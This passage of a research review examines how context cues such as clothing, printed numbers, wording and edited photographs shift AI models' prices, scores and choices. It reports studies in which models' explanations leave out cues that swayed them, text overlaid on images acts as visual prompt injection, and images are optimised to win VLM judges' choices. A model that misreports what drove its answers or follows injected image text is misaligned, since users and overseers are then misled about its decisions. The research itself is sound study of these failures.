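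Lee also told models that the photograph came from either a company website or a personal social media account. Companies style their pictures, so a smart backdrop should count for less on a company website. But Lee pooled the formal and party photographs and compared overall prices, which can't show whether the source changed the effect of the setting. GPT-5.6 showed the largest difference, with prices 1.34 times as high for the company website (interval 1.00 to 1.78). None of the four differences was statistically significant, though with so few sessions only a large effect would have reached significance.

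### Two photographs in one conversation

Lee ran another 278 sessions in which Claude, GPT-5.6 or GPT-4o priced two photographs one after the other, the formal one and either the yard or the party one. The price differences were much smaller than in separate sessions. Claude's formal price was 1.48 times its yard price (1.36 to 1.60), down from 3.32 times. GPT-5.6's ratio of formal to yard price fell from 1.33 to 1.10 (1.03 to 1.19), and its formal price was 0.92 times its party price, up from less than half. GPT-4o produced too few pairs of prices to analyse.

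One possible reason is that the first price acts as an anchor for the second. Another is that the model treats the two necklaces as one object and prices them consistently, as people did when they saw both of Hsee's ice creams. Lee asked the models whether the necklaces were the same. Claude never answered yes in 24 sessions (it answered no in 11 and said it couldn't determine this in 13), so an anchor is the better guess for Claude. GPT-5.6 answered yes in 49 of 62 sessions. If it had treated the necklaces as one object while pricing them, the correct ratio would be 1, and even its small remaining gap of 10% would be an error. However, it is unclear when Lee asked the question, because the account of the method puts it before the models learned that the necklace was the same, and the account of the results puts it afterwards.

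Claude's effect was more than twice as large when each conversation contained one photograph instead of two. A shopper who uploads several listings at once may therefore see much less of the effect than someone selling a single item.

### How much rests on one necklace

The four photographs differ in clothes, background, lighting and pose all at once, so nobody can say whether the blazer or the panelling raised the price. Lee proposes keeping the scene and lighting fixed and changing only the clothes, and adding a photograph of a person with no status cue.

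The intervals in the tables measure only how much the answers vary when the same model sees the same photograph again, and more sessions would shrink them further. They don't cover the variation between one formal photograph and another, or between pieces of jewellery, since only one necklace was tested. A second blazer, a different wearer or a chain that looked more obviously cheap might produce ratios well outside these intervals.

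Lee posted the protocol after collecting the data, so the study is not preregistered, and the paper describes every comparison as exploratory. This is a small concern for the price rise from flat-lay to formal, which anyone would have compared first, but a larger one for the labels attached to individual models. Calling GPT-5.6 a model that responds to ambience, for instance, explains one surprising price after the fact.

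The project also has no human baseline. Professional appraisers given the same photographs might show a ratio of 1.2 or of 3. The project's public files include a protocol for asking people, but Lee has not yet run it. Even those results would not show how much of the shift is legitimate, which only a count of real jewellery photographs could settle.

### Whether the models' explanations match their prices

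After each estimate from a single photograph, Lee asked the model which visual cues it had relied on. A keyword search found clothing, setting, lighting or related terms in 98% of Claude's answers, 96% of Kimi's, 80% of Grok's and 72% of GPT-5.6's. But the search also flagged 40% to 90% of the answers about the flat-lay, which contains no clothes, because words such as "background" and "lighting" triggered it. The percentages therefore show little more than that models readily mention context.

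At the end of the paired sessions, Lee revealed the true prices, explained that the necklace was the same, and asked whether the model would have given a different number if the person had dressed differently. Claude answered yes in 24 of 24 sessions, GPT-5.6 in 43 of 62 and GPT-4o in 34 of 192. Lee notes that the model with the largest shift also answered yes at the highest rate. But that comparison involves only two models, because GPT-4o has no measured shift and Kimi and Grok were not asked the question. The reveal also made the expected answer fairly obvious.

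Claude's answers are also hard to reconcile with its own prices. In half of its 24 sessions, the formal photograph was paired with the party one, and Claude's formal price in those sessions was 0.97 times its party price, a difference that could be chance. After pricing the necklace almost identically with both outfits, Claude said that a different outfit would have changed its price.

An earlier experiment gives more reason to distrust confessions of this kind. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) had six models match three handwritten exam answers to the writers' ages and sexes, then told them the correct matches and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 referred to stereotypes in 68 of 114 explanations, far more than any other model. Yet when given no background information about the answers, it was the least accurate of the six (23%, compared with 33% for guessing)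 and stated the highest confidence (88%).

Researchers have studied this problem for several years, mostly by adding an irrelevant cue to a question, then checking whether it changes the model's answer and whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the final answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

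Newer models mention planted hints more often, but the rates vary widely. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and found that, when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. A keyword count found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers, which are all that most users read. The rates also depend on the classification method, and three methods applied to the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

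Whether a VLM mentions a cue in an image depends greatly on the kind of cue. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked VLMs which of two objects was closer to the camera and planted several kinds of cue. Models trained to reason often mentioned a written hint, but hardly ever mentioned a thicker outline around one object or its position on the left or right. With other pictures, every model at least sometimes mentioned using the background to decide whether a bird was a land or a water species, but none mentioned using gender to judge whether a celebrity's hair was blond. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention the cues that seem reasonable to use. Clothing is a reasonable clue to the price of jewellery, so the frequent mentions of it in the necklace study fit this suggestion. A model might be much less likely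 to mention a wearer's race or accent.

A model can also name a cue and still follow it. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about the colours of shapes in 50 pictures that it got right without any cue. When marks on the image indicated a wrong colour, the model chose that colour 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its explanation did not mention the marks. When the prompt also recommended the same wrong colour in words, the model chose it 49 times, but only six explanations mentioned neither cue. The model acknowledged cues more often even though it followed them more often, so Claude's 24 admissions are compatible with a large halo effect.

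Lee's question about a different outfit requires a model to predict its own behaviour, a skill that Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested directly in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*. They gave ten VLMs either a film's plot summary or its poster, asked for the film's genres, and asked what the answer would be if the model had both. They then supplied the missing half. The answer changed on 70.1% of films for the median model and condition, yet the median predicted rate of change was at most 9.6% on this and three other tasks. The prompt may have encouraged low predictions, because it included a line telling models that repeating an answer was normal. When Javadov and colleagues removed that line for two of the models, the median predicted rate on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. If one line can triple the rate, then Claude's unanimous yes after a revealing preamble and GPT-4o's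 usual no may both depend a good deal on how the question was presented.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result with house prices. Seven models judged from a house's size and rooms whether it would sell for more than $1.5 million, and were then asked what change to the house would have reversed the verdict. When the change had to raise the price above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house the data allowed, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. That reverses the verdict but reveals almost nothing about the model's threshold. When asked for the smallest change that would work, o3 found it 24% of the time, and the other six models did worse. Most of the proposed changes were too small to alter the verdict.

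A model's explanation of its choice can also misreport what influenced that choice. Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, randomised the features of invented hotels to compare those a model cited with those that affected its choice. The rank correlation between the two was fairly high, ranging from 0.59 to 0.85 across twelve models. But a hotel's position in the list affected the models' choices without being mentioned, and the models cited brand far more than its tiny influence justified.

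In a loan example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026), adding one sentence about the applicant's religion reversed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. Neither explanation mentioned religion. One described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, while the other said good credit outweighed the same ratio. The blazer could easily change a necklace's price in the same way, while the explanation attributes the price to the weight of the links.

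Explanations can still help predict a model's behavior. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a model's explanation helps an observer model predict the first model's answers to similar questions. The explanations helped for all 18 models tested, closing 11% to 37% of the gap between the observer's accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every observer predicted the wrong answer.

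Training can improve such reports. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on choices, such as between condos, made by invented characters. Each character had randomly chosen weights for features like ceiling height, which the model never saw. When asked how much it weighed each feature, the model gave figures that correlated at .54 with the weights its choices implied. Training it to report other characters' weights raised this to .74. Because the weights were random, the model could not have guessed them from common sense, and GPT-4o without this training managed only .10. But both of these more encouraging studies spelled out every feature in text. Neither tested subtle cues in a photograph, the kind that Balasubramanian and colleagues found models mention least.

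## Numbers and wording that shift a model's estimate

A blazer is not a numerical cue, so Lee could measure how much the price rose but not what share of the cue passed into it. When the cue is a number, an experimenter can double it, leave the item unchanged, and measure how much of the increase appears in the estimate. People's estimates shift toward such numbers reliably on factual questions but unreliably on prices. Most experiments on models have also used facts or ratings, so they provide only indirect evidence about prices.

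### Measuring the pull

The *anchoring index* compares two estimates of the same thing, one made after a high number and one after a low number. Jhang calculates it on a log scale:

index = ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

Suppose an item is worth $100 and the anchors are $150 and $66.70, the true price multiplied and divided by 1.5. If a model answers $110 after the high anchor and $95 after the low one, the index is ln(110/95) / ln(150/66.7), or about 0.18. The index is 0 if the anchors have no effect, 1 if the model copies them, and negative if the estimates move in the opposite direction from the anchors.

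The older version of the index uses plain differences instead of logs. It also gives 0.18 in this example, but the two versions differ when the anchors are far apart. With anchors of $10 and $1,000 and estimates of $50 and $200, the plain index is 0.15 and the log index is 0.30. The log version suits prices better because a doubling counts the same at any price level. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, the log index is 0.31.

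A high index isn't always a fault. Imagine an appraiser who has her own estimate and treats the number as a second, independent opinion. If the errors in both are normally distributed on a log scale, with standard deviation *s* for her estimate and *t* for the number, the best combination gives the number a weight of

*w* = *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²).

Her log estimate then moves by *w* times any change in the log of the number, so her anchoring index is exactly *w*. If the number is as reliable as her own judgement, the index should be 0.5. If she is much surer of her own judgement, with *s* at 0.1 and *t* at 0.5, it should be about 0.04. A number from a roulette wheel carries no information about the price, so *t* is effectively infinite and the index should be 0 however unsure she is. An index of 0.5 could therefore be right when the number is another dealer's valuation but would be far too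 high when it is a room number on the wall.

### Ratings printed on photographs

In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) used 700 Google Street View photographs, 50 from each of 14 cities. Shalankin made six versions of each photograph, each with a different printed rating (0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10), for a total of 4,200 images. The text, such as "Rate this image as 8/10", appeared in black on a white box at a random position. Six small VLMs, with about 4 to 8 billion parameters each, then scored the visual appeal of each image from 0 to 10.

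All six models followed the printed numbers. The number explained 18% of the variance in scores for the most resistant model, Gemma-4-E4B, and 77% for the most susceptible, Qwen3-VL-8B, leaving less than a quarter for everything else, including the photographs themselves. When asked simply for a score, Qwen3-VL-8B gave every photograph the printed number whenever that number was 2, 4, 6 or 8. A printed 8 raised its average score by 3.37 points compared with the same photographs without text.

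The other models' scores shifted less. MiniCPM-V-4 lowered its scores by 1.93 points on average when the number was 0 and raised them by 1.04 when it was 8. Gemma-4-E4B's average never moved by a full point. There are no human ratings to show which scores were correct, but a 2 and an 8 can't both be right for the same street. The white box probably didn't cause the differences, because it was there at every rating and only the number in it changed.

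In tests of Qwen3-VL-4B with blurred and compressed street photographs, Shalankin reports that numerical anchors moved scores 2.5 times as much as severe image damage did. This comparison is weaker than it sounds. The average shift was 2.09 points for the anchors and 0.85 for the damage, but the second average includes mild damage as well as severe, and moderate compression raised the scores. The anchors' effect was still large, since their average shift was about the same size as the 2.15-point drop caused by the heaviest blur, which made the photographs almost unrecognisable.

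Reasoning did not remove the effect. Shalankin ran three of the models with and without an instruction to analyse the image step by step before scoring it. Each of the six numbers shifted the scores of all three models in both modes.

### An anchor or an instruction?

When an image contains the text "Rate this image as 8/10", a model that answers 8 may have let the number influence its judgement, which is anchoring, or it may have followed the text as an instruction. Security researchers call the second fault *visual prompt injection*, in which text inside an image overrides the user's request. Either fault would be just as harmful to anyone relying on the scores, but the copying by Qwen3-VL-8B looks a lot like visual prompt injection.

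Shalankin tried three other wordings on three of the models: "Score: 8/10", "Another person rated this 8/10" and a bare "8/10", with the number varying as before. All four wordings produced anchoring overall, so following a command can't be the whole explanation. "Score: 8/10" had the strongest effect even though it contains no command, and Qwen3-VL-4B copied the 8 outright. The phrase looks like a finished answer, so a model might treat it as a label someone had already given the picture.

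The bare number had no detectable effect on Gemma-4-E4B. That model's estimates apparently shifted only when some wording explained what the number was for, which would be unexpected if digits influenced estimates merely by being present. Qwen3-VL-8B was not among the three models tested with the new wordings, so it is unknown whether it would still copy the number without the command.

The remark about another person generally had the smallest effect of the four. With a printed 2, it lowered Gemma-4-E4B's scores by 0.28 points, compared with 0.57 for "Score: 2/10". A careful rater would give the remark the most weight, because it is the only one of the four that offers real evidence about the street. But none of the overlays labeled the number as arbitrary, so a model might reasonably have treated all of them as coming from someone who had looked at the street.

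In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, seven of eight judging models gave lower scores when the prompt included metadata containing an earlier score. The experiment measured the effect of the whole block of added text, so it doesn't show how much of the change came from the number itself.

### Irrelevant numbers in text

A typed prompt can make it much clearer that a number is irrelevant. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a set of 100 anchoring questions written with the help of a language model. Sixty follow the wheel-of-fortune procedure. The model is asked whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, for example, and then for its own estimate. The other 40 open with a statement containing an unrelated number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's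 weight.

Eleven models answered most questions 100 times in each condition. A question counted as anchored if the number made a statistically significant difference that was also larger than a set threshold. For the fjord type, the threshold was a plain index of 0.4. The share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B in its thinking mode to about 61% for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B, and was 27% for GPT-4o.

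The better models gave quite different results on the two types of question. The two reasoning models, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were anchored on about a third of the fjord-type questions but on only 5% and 15%, respectively, of the slot-machine type. A number that the questioner asks about may be a hint, whereas a slot machine's result is unrelated to pelicans, so part of the effect on fjord-type questions could be sensible inference. The smallest models did not show this drop. Llama-3.2-1B was anchored on 48% of the fjord-type questions and 68% of the slot-machine type.

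The slot-machine figures may overstate anchoring. Huang and colleagues measured it as the average percentage gap, in either direction, between answers with and without the number. Movement away from the number therefore counts as anchoring, and ordinary variation between sessions makes an answer more likely to pass the threshold. The significance test guards against results caused by that variation alone, but it doesn't exclude movement away from the number.

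Counting generated answers is also a slow way to detect a small shift. *Anchors in the Machine* instead computes the probability that a model gives to every answer from 0% to 100%, rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and uses them to calculate the average answer. The questions are variations on the United Nations one, such as the share of members that are Asian countries, and the anchors are usually 10 and 65. High anchors mostly raised the average answer. The typical shift was about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 for Tversky and Kahneman's participants, although that figure comes from one question and the models answered several. The six models, which include GPT-2, are very old, and the largest is Llama-2-7B.

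Some questions are probably more vulnerable because models are less sure of the answers, as experiments by Owusu and Feldman (2026) suggest. Under the weighting formula, a less confident estimator should have a higher index when the number is informative. But the index for a slot-machine number should be 0 at every level of confidence, so a higher index at low confidence is an error. This pattern is a problem for valuation because a photograph of an unbranded necklace gives a model little to be confident about.

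More recent models seem to be much less influenced by random numbers, at least on factual questions. When Jhang used randomly generated anchors, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an average index of about 0.95, which is close to copying the anchor. The larger gpt-oss-120b had an index of about 0.04, and the averages for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were also small. For gpt-oss-120b and Claude, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

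These figures are low partly because the models could answer some questions, such as the length of a river, from their training data without relying on an anchor. In pilot runs, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many of the questions that Jhang dropped the planned anchoring tests for them and kept only descriptive results. Valuation is different because the training data can't contain the price a particular second-hand necklace will sell for. In simulated price negotiations, which are closer to valuation, Takenami and colleagues (2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models, according to Jhang. Lou and Sun (2026), however, found persistent anchoring in the stronger GPT models they tested.

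An anchor's plausibility is easy to confuse with its relevance. An asking price of $60 for the necklace is both plausible and relevant, while a room number of 60 is plausible as a price but irrelevant to the necklace's value. Jhang can separate the two because the random generator and the reliable source supply identical numbers, so the difference between their indices shows how much the source matters. AnchorBench, a benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues (2026), also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones, across what Jhang calls "prompt pathways". Neither Shalankin's overlays nor the SynAnchors questions make this comparison with the number held fixed.

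### Tracing a number through a model

A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, to the next. Researchers with access to a model's internals can read or alter these states, and several have done so to study where in the model an anchor affects the estimate.

The simplest method is *probing*, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict something about the input from the hidden state at one layer. Shalankin trained probes on five VLMs to predict which rating was printed on the photograph, and by layer 12 they were at least 98% accurate in every model. Other probes predicted the score that the model gave to the photograph without any text. In four of the models these worked best later, between layers 16 and 29, which suggests that a model encodes the number before it finishes computing its score for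 the street. In Gemma-3-4B both kinds of probe peaked at layer 34, although Shalankin describes the pattern as true of all five models.

A probe can show that information is present at a layer, but not that the model uses it there. For example, probes could read the printed number from Gemma-4-E4B's states almost perfectly, yet the number moved that model's scores less than it moved any other model's.

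*Anchors in the Machine* instead uses *field attribution*, which requires only the model's output probabilities. It divides the prompt into four fields: the opening scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the number itself. It then tests all 16 combinations of keeping or deleting each field. The number's *Banzhaf value* for a given answer is the average change in that answer's log-probability from adding the number to each of the eight combinations of the other fields. The paper averages these values over all 101 answers and compares the averages for high and low anchors.

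That last average loses much of the relevant information. If the number 65 makes answers near 65 more likely and answers near 10 less likely, the two changes partly cancel, and the average mainly reflects whether the number makes percentages in general more likely as a continuation. This may explain why GPT-Neo's estimates usually rose with the anchor while the attribution to the anchor fell. In that study, the shifts in the answers are better evidence of anchoring than this average.

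*Activation patching* goes further than either method because it intervenes in the computation. Researchers record a model's internal values in a normal run, disturb the input in a second run, and then restore the recorded values at one place to see whether the original answer returns. Huang and colleagues did this in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the anchor, and the words "higher" and "lower", affected the answer only through layers in the first half of the model. Even there, they mattered no more than ordinary words naming the subject of the question. The analysis used only one model and ten questions, all chosen because they had produced anchoring.

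*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, published in June 2026, gives the most detailed account so far. It uses 100 questions from earlier studies of anchoring in people, each with nine possible answers that include the truth, a low anchor and a high anchor. A sentence about a slot machine introduces one of the anchors. The control prompt replaces the number in that sentence with a string of Xs of the same token length, so the two prompts are otherwise nearly identical. The paper measures how strongly the model prefers the correct option over the anchor option by the difference between their raw scores, before these are converted into probabilities. Anchors reduced this preference in all four models tested, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

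The paper next treats each model as a network of parts and connections and estimates how much each connection contributes to the lost preference for the correct answer. The method, *edge attribution patching*, multiplies the change in what a connection carries by the answer's sensitivity to that change. Because this is an approximation, the paper checks it by holding the highest-ranked connections at their values from the control prompt, setting everything else to its value from the anchored prompt, and measuring how much of the preference returns. With low anchors, holding 5% of the connections at their control values recovered about 92% of the lost preference in the basic Qwen model.

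High and low anchors shared about two-thirds of these top connections. Connections found with high anchors also worked nearly as well for low ones, so the two seem to be largely the same phenomenon within one model. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a basic model into an assistant, made a bigger difference. When the researchers applied the instruction-tuned Qwen's ranking to the basic version, the 92% fell to 29%. A repair aimed at particular connections might therefore stop working after a model's next round of training.

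The connections most important to anchoring were also in different layers in each model family. Llama's were in the early layers, consistent with Huang and colleagues' findings in a Llama model, while Qwen's were in the middle and later layers. Early anchoring may therefore be specific to Llama.

These findings all come from questions with listed answers, and the number of options affects the result. With nine options, the instruction-tuned Qwen moved towards both anchors on 66% of the questions. With two options, it did so on only 2%, and the high anchor lowered its answers on average. The same connections may not be involved when someone asks for the price of a necklace without listing possible answers. It is even less certain that they also carry the effect of a number in a photograph.

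Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026) did trace a visual judgement through a VLM's layers, though it involved neither an anchor nor a price. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, they showed 131 people and five VLMs a slanting line and a column of 11 dots. If extended, the line would hit the top dot, but people placed it between the fourth and fifth on average, and the models made the same kind of mistake. To see where the mistake arose in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the researchers used a *logit lens*, which reads each layer's state as if it came from the last layer and shows which word the model would produce. The correct digit, 1, was the top prediction in the middle layers. In the late layers, a 5 replaced it when the answer began "The line would hit the", but not when it began "The topmost dot is the".

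If valuations worked like this, a model might represent an undistorted price halfway through its layers and then overwrite it. But the test used only one drawing, for which the right answer was 1, so a general bias towards the digit 1 in the middle layers would produce the same result. The second sentence can also be completed without the picture, since the topmost dot is the first by definition. Watanabe and colleagues themselves recommend repeating the test with the correct dot in the middle of the column.

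### The same facts in different words

The wording of a request can also shift an estimate without adding a number, as the "75% lean" label did for people judging beef. There are fewer tests of this on current models than tests of anchoring. Jhang tested five models, including gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 and GPT-4o mini, using the matched success and failure rates described in the first section. The test used three pairs of problems, with correct answers of 43%, 46% and 57%, and measured the gap between a model's answers to the two versions in each pair.

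However, the version that gives failure rates is harder because it requires an extra step. Suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B succeed, and the groups make up 60% and 40% of the population. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46%. Given the failure rates of 50% and 60% instead, the model must calculate the overall failure rate, 54%, and subtract it from 100%. If it omits the subtraction, its two answers differ by 8 points because of an arithmetic error rather than a more negative view of the population.

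Two later results in the same study fit that explanation. Errors were close to their lowest when the model broke the calculation into short steps. The gap between the two wordings was also 3.88 percentage points wider when Jhang asked for several candidate answers with weights than without them. The two descriptions of the necklace's gold plating in the first section require no arithmetic, so asking for a price under each, with the same photograph, would be a cleaner test of framing and closer to the beef experiment.

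Labels on options are another kind of wording. Jhang compared random defaults with informed advice across 32 everyday decisions, asking models how likely it was that one of two options was better for the person concerned. Calling an option the default or the current arrangement had little effect on several of the models, but the adviser's recommendation moved every model's answers by more than 5 percentage points. A careful judge would behave in roughly this way, and the result is some of the better evidence that current models can tell an informative cue from an arbitrary one when the prompt explains the difference.

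In *Visual Input and Its Framing Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) asked seven VLMs to describe a breed of animal or a type of food in general, using a photograph only to indicate which one they meant. Some photographs showed the subject filling the frame, and others showed it in a wider scene, such as a dish on a table with people around it. This framing should not affect a general description, but the descriptions differed detectably with the framing in 71% of model-food combinations and 41% of model-breed combinations. For six of the seven models, close-ups of food more often led to descriptions dominated by taste, texture and appearance.

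Wang and colleagues collected no prices or scores, and different adjectives do not necessarily lead to a different valuation. But the wording could affect a price indirectly if one tool writes a listing from a seller's photograph and another estimates a price from that listing. The photograph's framing would then reach the second tool as part of the description of the goods.

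## Choices between products, rooms and houses

A shopping agent may compare several listings and buy one without ever stating a price, so a halo effect would change which listing it buys. Economists have long used choices like these to infer how much people value things, and researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

### From choices to a dollar value

The *logistic choice model* gives each option a score called its utility. This is the sum of the option's features, each multiplied by a coefficient for how much that feature matters. The chance of choosing option A over option B is then

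*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*U*(A) − *U*(B)))),

where *U* is the utility. Two options with equal utility each have a 50% chance, while a lead of 1 gives the better one 73% and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To estimate the coefficients, a researcher shows a model many pairs of options with varying features and finds the values that make its actual choices most probable.

Price is one of the features, and its coefficient is normally negative. A feature's coefficient divided by the price coefficient, with the sign reversed, is the willingness to pay for that feature, meaning the price increase that would exactly cancel its appeal. Suppose a harbour view adds 0.9 to a hotel room's utility and each extra dollar takes away 0.003. Then

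willingness to pay for the view = −(0.9 / −0.003) = $300

chance of choosing the view at $200 more = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.9 − 0.6))) = 57%.

If a model chooses more erratically, all its coefficients shrink by the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. But the ratio becomes unreliable when price hardly affects the choice. With a price coefficient of −0.00003, the same view would appear to be worth $30,000, even if no room in the experiment cost more than $400.

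A context cue, such as a backdrop or position on the page, can also have a coefficient, which should be zero if the cue is irrelevant.

### Editing the picture but not the item

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) tested whether VLMs choose an item more often after its picture is edited to look more appealing. The study used 100 pictures in each of four domains: products, houses of similar price, hotel rooms and lobbies, and computer-generated job candidates. An image-editing model received a short request to make each picture more appealing without changing the item. For example, it could alter the background and lighting but not the structure of a hotel room. Nine VLMs, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then chose between two pictures at a time. Each VLM saw every pair in both orders, and Cherep and colleagues set aside the pairs for which the answer depended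 on the order.

A single edit raised the probability of choosing a picture by roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Averaged over the four domains, the increase ranged from 0.21 to 0.36 across models, and was largest for Qwen-3-VL.

Cherep and colleagues then repeated the editing for up to 30 rounds. In their most successful procedure, two versions of a picture competed, a panel of VLM judges voted, and a language model used the judges' criticisms to write new editing instructions for the loser. GPT-5.2 chose original pictures 33% of the time, pictures with a single edit 57% of the time and fully optimised pictures 67% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100% because each is an average over contests with the other two versions. The originals competed only against edited pictures, so their 33% would be higher in a marketplace where most sellers had not edited theirs.

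To find recurring themes in the edits, Cherep and colleagues had a VLM describe the changes and a language model group the descriptions. Products moved from plain backgrounds into kitchens, gardens and furnished rooms, with warm light, plants and sometimes a person's hands. Houses gained twilight skies, lit windows and lusher gardens, and lost their power lines. Hotels gained greenery, velvet, marble and well-dressed guests. For job candidates, the edits replaced casual clothes with suits and plain backgrounds with offices, much like the difference between Lee's recycling yard and formal photographs. Cherep and colleagues tried three optimisation procedures, and all of them produced similar themes.

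To check that the themes affected choices, the researchers combined them in a single editing instruction. The resulting pictures did nearly as well as the optimised ones for hotels and houses, and slightly better than them for job candidates. For products, they did worse than pictures made with a plain request for something more appealing, probably because a setting that suits a backpack doesn't suit a bed. Using separate themes for each product category raised the figure to 59%, compared with 56% for the plain request, a difference that could be due to chance.

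It is less clear how much of this is a halo effect. Cherep and colleagues asked people to match each original picture to its optimised version, and both raters got it wrong for only 11 of the 400 pairs, ten of them portraits. The items therefore stayed recognisable, but the edits could still have made some houses worth more, because they sometimes added patios, pools, fire pits and outdoor kitchens. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that some edits added "minor amenities" that would make choosing the edited picture partly rational, but a pool is more than a minor amenity.

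The product pictures are better evidence of bias, since a buyer of a lamp doesn't get the living room around it. But some edits opened up a product to show its contents, which gives a buyer useful information about it. The instructions also combined all the themes for a domain, so the effect of lighting or background alone is unknown.

### People prefer the edited pictures too

Cherep and colleagues also recruited 154 people for three studies. In the first, 64 people chose between the same kinds of pictures. They picked originals about 30% of the time, pictures with a single edit 56% to 62% of the time, and optimised pictures 62% to 68% of the time. A single edit thus raised the rate by 26 to 32 percentage points, well within the range for the models. A VLM that prefers the staged lamp chooses roughly as a human shopper would, although that doesn't make the preference correct.

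People and models differed more in the second study, in which 50 people compared the final pictures from the three optimisation procedures. The participants had almost no preference, choosing the three kinds of picture 52%, 51% and 48% of the time. Qwen-3-VL chose pictures from the most successful procedure 77% of the time and those from the least successful one only 13%. Fifty people are too few to reveal small differences, but a gap as large as Qwen's would have been obvious. The long optimisation, which used a VLM as its judge, apparently found features that affect VLMs but have little effect on people. A seller who tuned photographs for shopping agents could therefore gain an advantage that the same photographs would not bring with human buyers.

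### Evening out the pictures before the choice

Cherep and colleagues tested one defence, which they call *image normalisation*. Before the VLM chooses, they give both pictures to an image-editing model and instruct it to even out anything irrelevant to the task, such as lighting. Three rounds of this brought the VLMs' choices closer to 50-50 than one round did, but the models still favoured the optimised pictures. Their answers also changed more often when the order of the pictures changed. That would be expected if their preferences had become weaker, because picture order can then change the choice more easily.

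Normalisation helped people to a similar extent. In the third human study, 40 people saw pictures after three rounds of normalisation. They chose original products about 50% of the time, up from 34% without normalisation, so the edited versions no longer had an advantage. The figure reached only 43% for hotels, up from 28%, and just above 40% for houses and portraits.

Normalisation moves the optimised picture back towards its original, but it also adds some of the optimised picture's improvements to the unedited one. The agent then compares two pictures that neither seller posted. If one house really did have a better garden, normalisation might remove that difference too, which would make the choice fairer to the sellers but worse for the buyer.

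### What a hotel room's extras are worth

Cherep's pictures had no prices, so the results can't be converted into money. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, included prices but used only text. They simulated a user delegating a hotel booking to a model, which had to choose between two rooms described in a few sentences. The rooms differed in view, floor, price and four other features, all taken from a 2015 study by Masiero and colleagues of guests at a medium-sized Hong Kong hotel. Three models made 240 choices each, then repeated them with the order of the rooms reversed. The table gives the willingness to pay from the first round, in Hong Kong dollars.

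| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Free smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |

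All three models valued the club and the refundable booking far more than the guests did, and the view less. Reusens and colleagues treat the guests' values as a reference point rather than the right answer, which is sensible because those values come from one hotel and tastes differ. Llama's two highest values are also less exact than they look. Rooms cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200, so prices never differed by more than HK$1,600, and no choice tested whether the model would pay HK$1,874 extra for anything.

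Llama also tended to choose whichever room came first. Dividing the estimated effect of coming first by the price coefficient, as for any other feature, gives it a value of roughly HK$960 in one round and HK$660 in the other, more than a harbour view in both. Gemini's preference for the first room was worth only about HK$100 in the first round. Order affected some smaller models so much that Reusens and colleagues could not estimate sensible values from their choices, and Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first room.

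A longer description also raised a feature's value. When the prompt left out that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, each model's willingness to pay for the club fell by about half. This is partly reasonable, because a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that might offer nothing. Adding two sentences about celebrities' boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled Gemini's value for the harbour view and more than quadrupled the other two models' values. That increase is harder to defend, because anyone booking a harbour view could already expect boats and water.

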